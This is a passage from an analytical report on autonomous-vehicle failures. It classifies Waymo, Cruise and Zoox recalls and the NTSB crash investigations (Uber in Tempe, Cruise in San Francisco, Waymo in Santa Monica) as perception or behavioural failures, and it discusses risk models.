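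The categories were foreground, background and weather, so even a correct label would not separate perception failures from behavioural ones. "Weather" could mean that rain hid a vehicle from the cameras, or that the network detected the vehicle but planned to drive too fast for the rain.

Agreement with experts is also weak evidence that a cause is right. In one rainy example, the experts' explanation and the two GPT-4o explanations all attribute the failure to a slippery road. But the failures in this study are planned paths that would have hit another road user, and no car had driven them, so a loss of grip could not have caused them.

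Ma and colleagues tested the causes indirectly, by using them to generate new training videos rather than by replaying the failures. The end-to-end network UniAD had an average collision rate of 0.31% before the extra training. Adding videos generated without GPT-4o's diagnoses left the rate at 0.31%, while using the diagnoses to choose the videos reduced it to 0.19%. The diagnoses were therefore useful for finding relevant training scenes. Their claim to have corrected 62.5% of failures is harder to accept, because the total in their own case study fell only from 22 to 14, or by 36%.

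*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a stricter check for software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. An AI model must name the step where the agent went wrong and propose a different action. The researchers reset the environment to just before that step, take the proposed action and let the agent continue alone. They repeat this several times, and the model's score is the share of reruns in which the agent completes its task.

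The same check would work for a modular self-driving car. If a vision-language model attributes a collision to the detector missing a cyclist, engineers can add her to the detector's output, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the car still hits her. They should also try the reference planner with the original perception output, because in 25 of the 100 invented failures, testing either cause alone would confirm it.

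## What recall filings say went wrong

Engineers need a car's logs to replay its failure, and the companies that run driverless services rarely share them. When a company recalls its software, though, US law requires it to describe the defect in a public report. These descriptions are short and sometimes vague, but few other official documents explain why a driverless car failed on a public road.

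### What a recall report contains

A company that decides its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. For a driverless-car company, the defect is usually in the software, and the company usually fixes it by updating its own fleet. The company may have installed the update months before it files the report.

A recall report gives the number of vehicles, the estimated share with the defect, a description of the defect and its danger, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. NHTSA checks the report for missing information. When Waymo recalled its cars because of a problem with flooded roads but had no final remedy, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing one.

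The form also has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025, on school buses), 26E026 (2026, on flooded roads) and 26E035 (2026, on freeway construction), so readers have to work out the cause from the description, the list of events and the remedy. The school bus report traces the failure to one software release, while the construction report gives two reasons joined by "and/or".

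NHTSA's summaries contain less detail than the companies' reports. In its letter acknowledging the construction recall, NHTSA wrote that cars might enter a closed construction zone but left out both of the reasons Waymo gave. Anyone classifying recalls by cause therefore needs the company's report.

### Waymo's eight recalls

Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and it filed two more in November. The table classifies all eight by the defect Waymo described, even where something else may have contributed.

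| Filed | Vehicles | Known incidents | Stated defect | Stated remedy | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions | Wrong forecast of how a towed pickup truck would move | Software update | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | Software rated a utility pole as unlikely to cause damage | Corrected ratings and maps | Scene interpretation |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software released in November 2024 | Unclear |
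| December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | Staying put now outranks clearing the way | Prediction and planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Cars could slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy to follow | Planning |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise construction zones | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed | Mixed |
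| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | Still in development; freeway driving suspended | Mixed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Poor response to people directing traffic by hand | Software update | Scene interpretation or planning |

The classification of the utility pole case depends on where perception ends. The car was driving down an alley in Phoenix, and its software had given the pole a low "damage score", as if hitting it would do little harm. Estimating the damage from a collision is scene interpretation, so the failure is perceptual under the broad convention but behavioural under the narrow one.

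The recall over chains and gates is harder to classify because the stated defect fits two explanations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that predates the 7 November 2024 release. A car might hit a chain because its sensors barely register something so thin, or because the software detects the chain but treats it as something the car can drive through.

The totals for the eight recalls are:

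| | Narrow convention | Broad convention |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 5 | 3 |
| Perceptual | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed or unclear | 3 | 4 |

None of Waymo's recalls clearly involves a perception failure under the narrow convention, which supports the view that behaviour is the main remaining problem. That support is weaker if one counts collisions, because 16 of the 20 listed in the recalls were with chains, gates and similar barriers, and the cause of those is unclear.

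Other companies' recalls also lean towards behaviour. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled 80 cars in September 2022 because they could wrongly forecast another vehicle's path during a left turn, or react too slowly when the path changed. In April 2023 it recalled 300 after one misjudged the movement of an articulated bus and ran into the back of it. That case is borderline, because estimating how a visible bus is moving is perception, while forecasting its next movement is prediction. After a crash in October 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month because they could pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. Amazon's Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 over a wrong forecast of another car's movement, and 332 that December because they could cross the centre line near intersections.

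But recalls probably overstate behaviour's share of the risk. A car with a wrong priority tends to repeat the same mistake whenever the situation recurs, and people notice when a car drives past a school bus. If a detector misses one pedestrian in ten million miles, engineers may find no repeatable defect to recall. The pole and flood recalls each followed a single event, but in both cases Waymo could identify a general weakness behind the event.

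Companies also choose the wording of their filings, and they may prefer to attribute a defect to the car's priorities, which an update can change, rather than suggest that its sensors are inadequate. In its school bus report, for example, Waymo states that the full sensor suite still worked while cars were passing the buses. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the logs.

The number of vehicles in a recall is a poor measure of how serious the defect is. Waymo's recalls usually cover every driverless car with the affected software, so the rise from 444 vehicles to 4,488 mostly reflects a growing fleet. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. If each car encounters a certain situation once in 1,000 years of service, a fleet of 444 encounters it about every 27 months and a fleet of 4,488 about every 12 weeks. So the fact that five of Waymo's eight recalls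 came in the twelve months to November 2026 does not show that its software got worse.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and in the autumn of 2025 this aim conflicted with the rule about stopping.

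Waymo told NHTSA that the problem began with a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software could now treat the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

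The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and drove on before the bus retracted its arm. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. A media report of one incident prompted a federal investigation. According to NHTSA, the car in that incident came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it, where the bus had also extended an arm to control children crossing. The Austin school district in Texas reported 19 incidents.

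Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the defect, but no collisions. It installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. It decided to file a recall in early December, after comparing its record with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

This is a multiple-point insufficiency in ISO's sense. The existing rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, and the new predictions would have been less harmful without it. Waymo's correction kept the rule but ranked staying stopped for the bus above it. Both insufficiencies are behavioural under either convention. The cars had stopped or begun to stop, so they had presumably detected the bus and its signals. Waymo attributed the decision to drive on to the on-board software and did not mention any involvement by remote staff.

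In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether Waymo's update had failed to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

A recall remedy is a little like counterfactual replay on public roads. If the cars still pass school buses after the update, either it did not fully correct the priorities or there is another cause. For example, the cars might be failing to detect the lights. Waymo's explanation of the 12 citations could be correct but cover only one of the causes.

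### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, slowed down and drove in anyway. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather.

Waymo likewise told NHTSA that on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. This is the clearest planning failure among the eight recalls, because a planner that stopped when the software detected possible deep water would have prevented it.

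Better perception might have prevented it too. The software had detected "potentially untraversable" water, which suggests that its depth estimate was uncertain. With an accurate depth, the same planner might have stopped. Waymo did not explain why the defect was limited to faster roads. The planner may have given more weight there to the danger of stopping in traffic. If so, it weighted that real risk too heavily against the uncertain risk from the water.

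Waymo first responded, on the day of the incident, by using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain and left perception and planning unchanged. Such a restriction can reduce the risk without anyone learning why the car failed, and a better safety record afterwards would not show that the software could now handle a flood.

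### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's construction recall covers 13 incidents on three dates. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Nobody was hurt in any of the incidents, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

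The 13 incidents were not independent. The cars ran the same kind of software, so one confusing layout could cause several incidents on the same day. The count therefore depends partly on how many Waymo cars passed the cones before the company reacted.

In both the June version of the report to NHTSA and the amended one of July, Waymo wrote that the software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. At least three different errors fit that description:

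| What the software did | Narrow convention | Broad convention |
|---|---|---|
| Did not detect the cones or signs | Perception | Perception |
| Detected them but did not recognise that they closed the lane | Behaviour | Perception |
| Recognised the closure but entered the lane to avoid something else | Behaviour | Behaviour |

The report is more specific about Phoenix, where the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. That rules out a pure error of priorities, but "recognize" could mean either that the software missed the signs or that it failed to understand them. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) paraphrases the reason as a failure to "detect" closure signs. That would make it a perception failure under either convention, but Waymo's own wording is less specific.

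For the Bay Area incidents, Waymo gave both reasons, again joined by "and/or". The two errors can also combine. Suppose a planner gives each path penalty points and picks the path with the fewest. A lorry drifts towards the car, and staying beside it gets 150 points. Moving between the cones gets 100 points if the software recognises that they close the lane, and only 20 if it does not. The car therefore drives between the cones whether or not the software recognises the closure.

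Engineers would have to correct both the car's recognition and its priorities to keep it out of the closed lane. Correcting recognition alone raises the lane's penalty from 20 points to 100, which is lower than the penalty for staying beside the lorry, so the car would still enter. Changing only the priorities, so that a recognised closure carries a penalty of 400 points, would let the car enter any closed lane it failed to recognise, because that lane's penalty would remain 20.

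Waymo corrected both with an update it began installing on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June.

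Most of these improvements depend on recognition, because a car must recognize a construction zone before it can slow down for it or rank it above another hazard. As part of the remedy, Waymo also made changes outside the driving software. It improved how it identified planned construction zones in advance and enabled remote staff to help more when a car entered one. These changes could prevent incidents even if the software had not improved, but they would be less useful for closures that nobody had told Waymo about.

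### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or injury. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but the three cars on 9 November still drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

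The next day, a Waymo car reached a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. The car tried to pass on the shoulder, and the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country the following week, and on 19 November it filed the two recalls.

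Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871. The June recall, which covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, also totalled 3,871. The November recalls include the sixth generation as well, so 4,488 is probably right and 3,871 was probably carried over from June.

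The stated cause is less certain. Waymo said publicly only that its cars might enter a closed lane and continue in it in unusual circumstances. Wilkins quotes a fuller description, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the DMV but links them to the recall filing, so they are probably Waymo's. If so, Waymo again named both recognition and the response to it, this time joining them with "and".

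A car that fails to recognise a closed lane will usually fail to avoid it too, so "failing to avoid" may describe a second error or just the result of the first. The recall is therefore mixed under the broad convention, but it could be entirely behavioural under the narrow one if the cars detected the cones.

The June remedy addressed both of the reasons Waymo gave, but the problem returned, so the remedy was incomplete. It may still have helped. Waymo had 13 known incidents in April and May and 11 in October and early November, when its fleet was larger, but a fair comparison would also need the number of construction zones its cars passed safely in each period. Wilkins writes that the October incidents involved both generations of the system. The two generations carry different sensors, so a weakness in one set of sensors is unlikely to explain all of those incidents.

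Waymo could learn more about the cause by replaying the 11 incidents. If the original planner stays out of the lane once engineers mark it as closed, failure to recognise the closure was a cause. To tell whether the software failed to detect the cones or to interpret them, engineers would first add only the missing cones and check whether it then identified the closure.

The car at the roadblock probably made a different mistake. It steered for the shoulder, which suggests that it had detected the police cars and treated them as slow traffic to overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock confused him but he stayed behind the police, and he argues that driving is social as well as rule-based. His explanation fits what the car did, though it is a commentator's reading of a video. Failing to understand what a police car's weaving means counts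 as a behavioural failure under the narrow convention and a perceptual one under the broad.

### Directing traffic by hand

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car had probably obeyed a signal to wait and then started moving. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

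Better detection might not have helped, because the officer may have been out of view of every sensor on the car at that moment. A human driver in the same position would remember the instruction and keep waiting. The software may have dropped the instruction when the officer went out of view, or kept it and proceeded anyway. Both errors are behavioural under the narrow convention, but the first could count as a perception failure under the broad one, because the car's picture of the intersection would no longer have included the officer's instruction to stop.

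## What crash investigations found

Recall reports leave out the car's logs, but crash investigators sometimes obtain them. The logs record what the software detected, what it predicted and when it braked. Investigators have published detailed findings from the logs on two serious crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. In a third case, a Waymo car hit a child in January 2026, and federal investigators had published only preliminary findings by March.

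### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car. Wan and colleagues used this collision to show that describing a crash from the outside reveals little about its cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

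| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
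| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car first detected her from about 107 metres away. Gentle braking, at 4 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 50 metres.

But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only for a planned turn.

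Avoiding her now required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

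Correct perception would probably have prevented the crash, though the NTSB says only that it "might" have. The software did not predict by default that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but it could do so from the pedestrian's velocity if it tracked and classified the person consistently.

Better prediction would probably also have prevented the crash, even with the same changing classifications. If the software had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Uber later made this change. Whether it counts as better prediction is debatable, because estimating an object's motion is part of perception. Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar weakness in Apollo, which did not brake for a pedestrian it kept treating as a new object.

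It is less certain that better planning would have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much less severe. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, just short of the point of impact.

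The perception and planning failures were also connected. Uber's engineers designed the planner to hold back braking because they did not trust the software's detections, and they might have designed it differently if perception had been more reliable.

Two simulations suggest that the crash was avoidable, but neither isolates the effect of one part of the system. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so it in effect corrected perception as well as braking. Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified her correctly, predicted her path and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then, Uber had changed both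 how the software predicted paths and how it braked.

The findings on the Uber crash support more than one explanation. KPBS (2019) reported that the car did not recognise the woman it hit as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe if she had been attentive. NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. These explanations are compatible, because correcting any one of several failures could have saved the pedestrian's life.

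### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. The impact and the dragging had different causes.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and parts of the published version are redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined Exponent's findings with those of a separate legal review. The timeline below draws on both.

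| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal; the robotaxi is travelling at 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
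| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi's software had tracked and classified the pedestrian correctly for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether the Nissan would hit her. According to Exponent, a contributing factor was that the software did not anticipate that she might re-enter the robotaxi's lane.

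Better behaviour could have kept the robotaxi from hitting the pedestrian. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was more than 20 metres from where it eventually hit her, and even gentle braking would have stopped it in about 8 metres. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi's collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have avoided contact.

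Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds were available. This makes the robotaxi's performance look less poor, but it does not change the result of the counterfactual test, because a computer can react much faster than a person.

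Koopman criticises the robotaxi's earlier behaviour too. It accelerated by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would be clear before the robotaxi arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would also have been further away when she fell.

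Perfect perception might also have prevented the impact, but only if the robotaxi had sent a braking command no later than the moment she landed. To brake any earlier, the software would have had to predict where she would fall. Better tracking would probably have made the impact less severe, because the robotaxi did not send the command until half a second after she landed.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

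Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but it wrongly identified a side impact and pulled over.

Just before impact, the front of the car hid all but the pedestrian's raised leg from the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the car pulled over. Exponent called this misjudgement the root cause of the dragging. The intermittent classification did not contribute, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response to a collision.

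An accurate position would therefore have prevented the dragging. Better planning with the same perception would also have prevented it, for example a rule to remain stationary after hitting anything that might be a person. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. It started again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before they had connected to it.

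A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly. With a correct map, the car might have stayed there. This error is neither a perception failure nor a behavioural one, although better perception of the road might have compensated for it.

The car could have dragged her much further. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software classified as a malfunction.

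The defect stated in the recall that followed looks behavioural, but Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) also says that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and Exponent traced that mistake to perception. Other recalls with similarly worded defects could also stem from perception errors. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still, but the update changed a subsystem that both detects collisions and chooses the response, so Cruise's statement does not show which part it corrected.

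### Waymo in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, this was the second case in federal records of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

Waymo wrote that the child "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a double-parked SUV", as quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video from the car and the school, instead describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the SUV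 in front. The difference matters because drivers can expect children to get out of cars queuing beside a school at drop-off time.

The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. Waymo said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact.

If Waymo is right about the detection, better perception would not have helped, because there was nothing to detect earlier. But the logs could show that the sensors picked up something sooner, such as an opening door or feet moving beneath the SUV.

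A slightly lower speed probably would have helped. For the same braking force over the same distance, the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds is constant:

17² − 6² = 253

A car that began braking at the same point from 15.9 mph would have stopped just as it reached the girl. The Waymo car had left a 15 mph zone only about 12 metres before the impact. At 15 mph, it would probably have stopped in time. This is a rough estimate because the speeds are rounded, and a slower car would also have arrived later, when she was further across.

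The lower speed would have cost less than two seconds over 100 metres. But no practical speed protects against every child who might run out. Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to react and can brake at 8 metres per second squared:

| Distance at which a child appears | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 5 metres | 15 mph |
| 3 metres | 11 mph |
| 1.5 metres | 7 mph |

This was therefore a behavioural failure if a competent driver would have passed that queue more slowly. The case for slowing down was much stronger than on an ordinary street, because it was drop-off time and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). It looks like a behavioural failure, because the car could have slowed for the danger before the girl appeared. It would be a perception failure under the broad convention if the car failed to recognise that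 children might run out there.

Waymo compared the car with "a fully attentive human driver" (Education Week, 2026) and claimed that the car braked faster than a person could have (Cota-Robles, 2026, *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica*). This is plausible, because if the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, it needed only about 3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6. A driver who reacted 0.4 seconds later would have covered that distance before braking and hit the girl at nearly 17 mph.

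That comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. A careful human might have reacted more slowly but approached the queue at 12 mph. Koopman raises a related objection to Exponent's report on the Cruise crash. He thinks the report switches between standards of comparison.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. NTSB's preliminary report did not give a probable cause or the car's speed in the 15 mph zone.

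### What the logs add

The public usually learns about such crashes from much less detailed descriptions. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed with NHTSA about a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV crossed three lanes of traffic towards a Waymo car, which "began to slow to yield" before the SUV hit it head-on. The report does not record how long before impact the car detected the SUV or began to brake.

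A vehicle can react late and still be accurately described as having taken avoiding action. NHTSA (2025) closed its investigation of Cruise after reviewing 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. It wrote that the Cruise vehicle "took avoiding action" in all five. The robotaxi in San Francisco braked before impact but, according to its logs, had slowed by only half a mile per hour.

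Companies also choose what footage to show. The video Cruise showed the media ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. Four days after the crash, Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) described prediction as the hardest part of driving for an autonomous car. That description fits the first impact, but reporters who had seen only Cruise's video could not have known that the car then misjudged where the pedestrian was.

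With the two phases of the Cruise crash counted separately, the counterfactual test gives these results:

| Event | Would correct perception alone have prevented it? | Would better behaviour alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, collision | Probably | Probably |
| Cruise, first impact | Possibly, with no time to spare | Yes, by braking when the Nissan hit her |
| Cruise, dragging | Yes | Yes |
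| Waymo, collision | Probably not | Yes, if a competent planner would have driven at about 15 mph or less |

Two of the four events probably had both perception and behavioural causes, and the Cruise car's first impact may have too. None was purely a perception failure. Four events, two of them from the same crash, are far too few to estimate how much of the risk each kind of failure causes, and the Uber and Cruise programmes have both ended.

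Hindsight also biases people towards the behavioural explanation. Anyone who knows that a child ran out from behind an SUV can think of a planner that would have passed the SUV more slowly. A fairer test would require investigators to decide, before looking at the crash, how fast a competent planner would pass a school queue.

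## From counts of failures to shares of risk

Investigations can show why a particular crash happened, but they cover too few crashes to show how much of the remaining risk comes from each cause. Counts of test drivers' takeovers and fleet crashes are much larger, but turning them into shares of risk also requires knowing how often each kind of failure ends in a crash and how much harm the crash does.

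### Why the most frequent failure may not do the most harm

Call any situation in which the car must react to avoid a crash a hazard. Let *p* be the chance that perception fails in a hazard, *q*₁ the chance of a crash if it does, and *q*₀ the chance of a crash when perception is right. Then:

crashes per hazard = *p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀

The first term covers crashes after a perception failure. The second covers crashes in which perception was right and the car behaved badly.

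If *p* is 0.0001, *q*₁ is 0.5 and *q*₀ is 0.0001, then in a million hazards perception fails 100 times, and 50 of those failures end in a crash. Perception works in the other 999,900 hazards, and about 100 of those end in a crash. Behaviour therefore causes about twice as many crashes as perception.

But if crashes after missed detections are three times as harmful as crashes after behavioural failures, perception causes 150 units of harm and behaviour 100. A factor of three is plausible, because a car that hasn't detected someone doesn't brake for them. At 11 metres per second, it hits them with 3.4 times the kinetic energy it would have after braking to 6 metres per second.

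The balance between the two causes is sensitive to each number. If a better detector cuts *p* to a tenth of its value, perception causes five crashes per million hazards and behaviour still causes 100. A planner that slows down when perception is uncertain could also prevent some of the crashes caused by perception, by lowering *q*₁, so those crashes are behavioural failures too by the usual counterfactual test.

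Few of these quantities are public for any deployed car:

| Quantity | What is public |
|---|---|
| *p*, chance that perception fails | Benchmark scores for research detectors |
| *q*₁, chance of a crash after a failure | Simulations with injected errors, mostly using old software |
| *q*₀, chance of a crash with correct perception | Simulations with privileged planners |
| Hazards per mile | No figure for a deployed fleet |
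| Crashes per mile | Waymo's driverless fleet; most other companies publish crashes without miles |
| Harm per crash | Broad bands of injury severity |

Waymo's crash rate is the number of hazards per mile multiplied by the right-hand side of the formula. Many combinations of *p*, *q*₁ and *q*₀ would give the same rate, so we cannot tell from the rate alone how much of the risk comes from perception failures and how much from behavioural failures.

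### A model of hazards at intersections

Researchers can assume values for the missing quantities and calculate what follows. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, did this for a car on multilane roads. In their model, the car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and needs to brake. They took the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers.

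In the model, each time the car needs to brake, perception detects the hazard either immediately or after a short delay. The driving policy, which covers planning and any safety monitor, can then fail, and its failure rate can be higher after a late detection. An accident counts as serious if the car was travelling fast and as minor if it was slow.

Popov and colleagues first let only one part fail at a time. These are the chances of an accident after 9,100 hours of driving:

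| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, which overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy, with a failure rate of 0.00001 | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

These figures give a factor of about 12 for serious accidents and 17 for minor ones, although the paper describes the difference as two orders of magnitude. As Popov and colleagues acknowledge, the two inputs are also different kinds of quantity, a probability per hazard and a rate over time.

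Popov and colleagues then let both perception and the driving policy fail. Across ten combinations of settings, the results fell into two tight groups, one for each failure rate of the policy, and they concluded that this rate dominates safety. But the five combinations with the worse policy also had the worst perception, so perception may explain some of the gap between the groups. Within the better group, making perception failures ten times as common barely changed the results.

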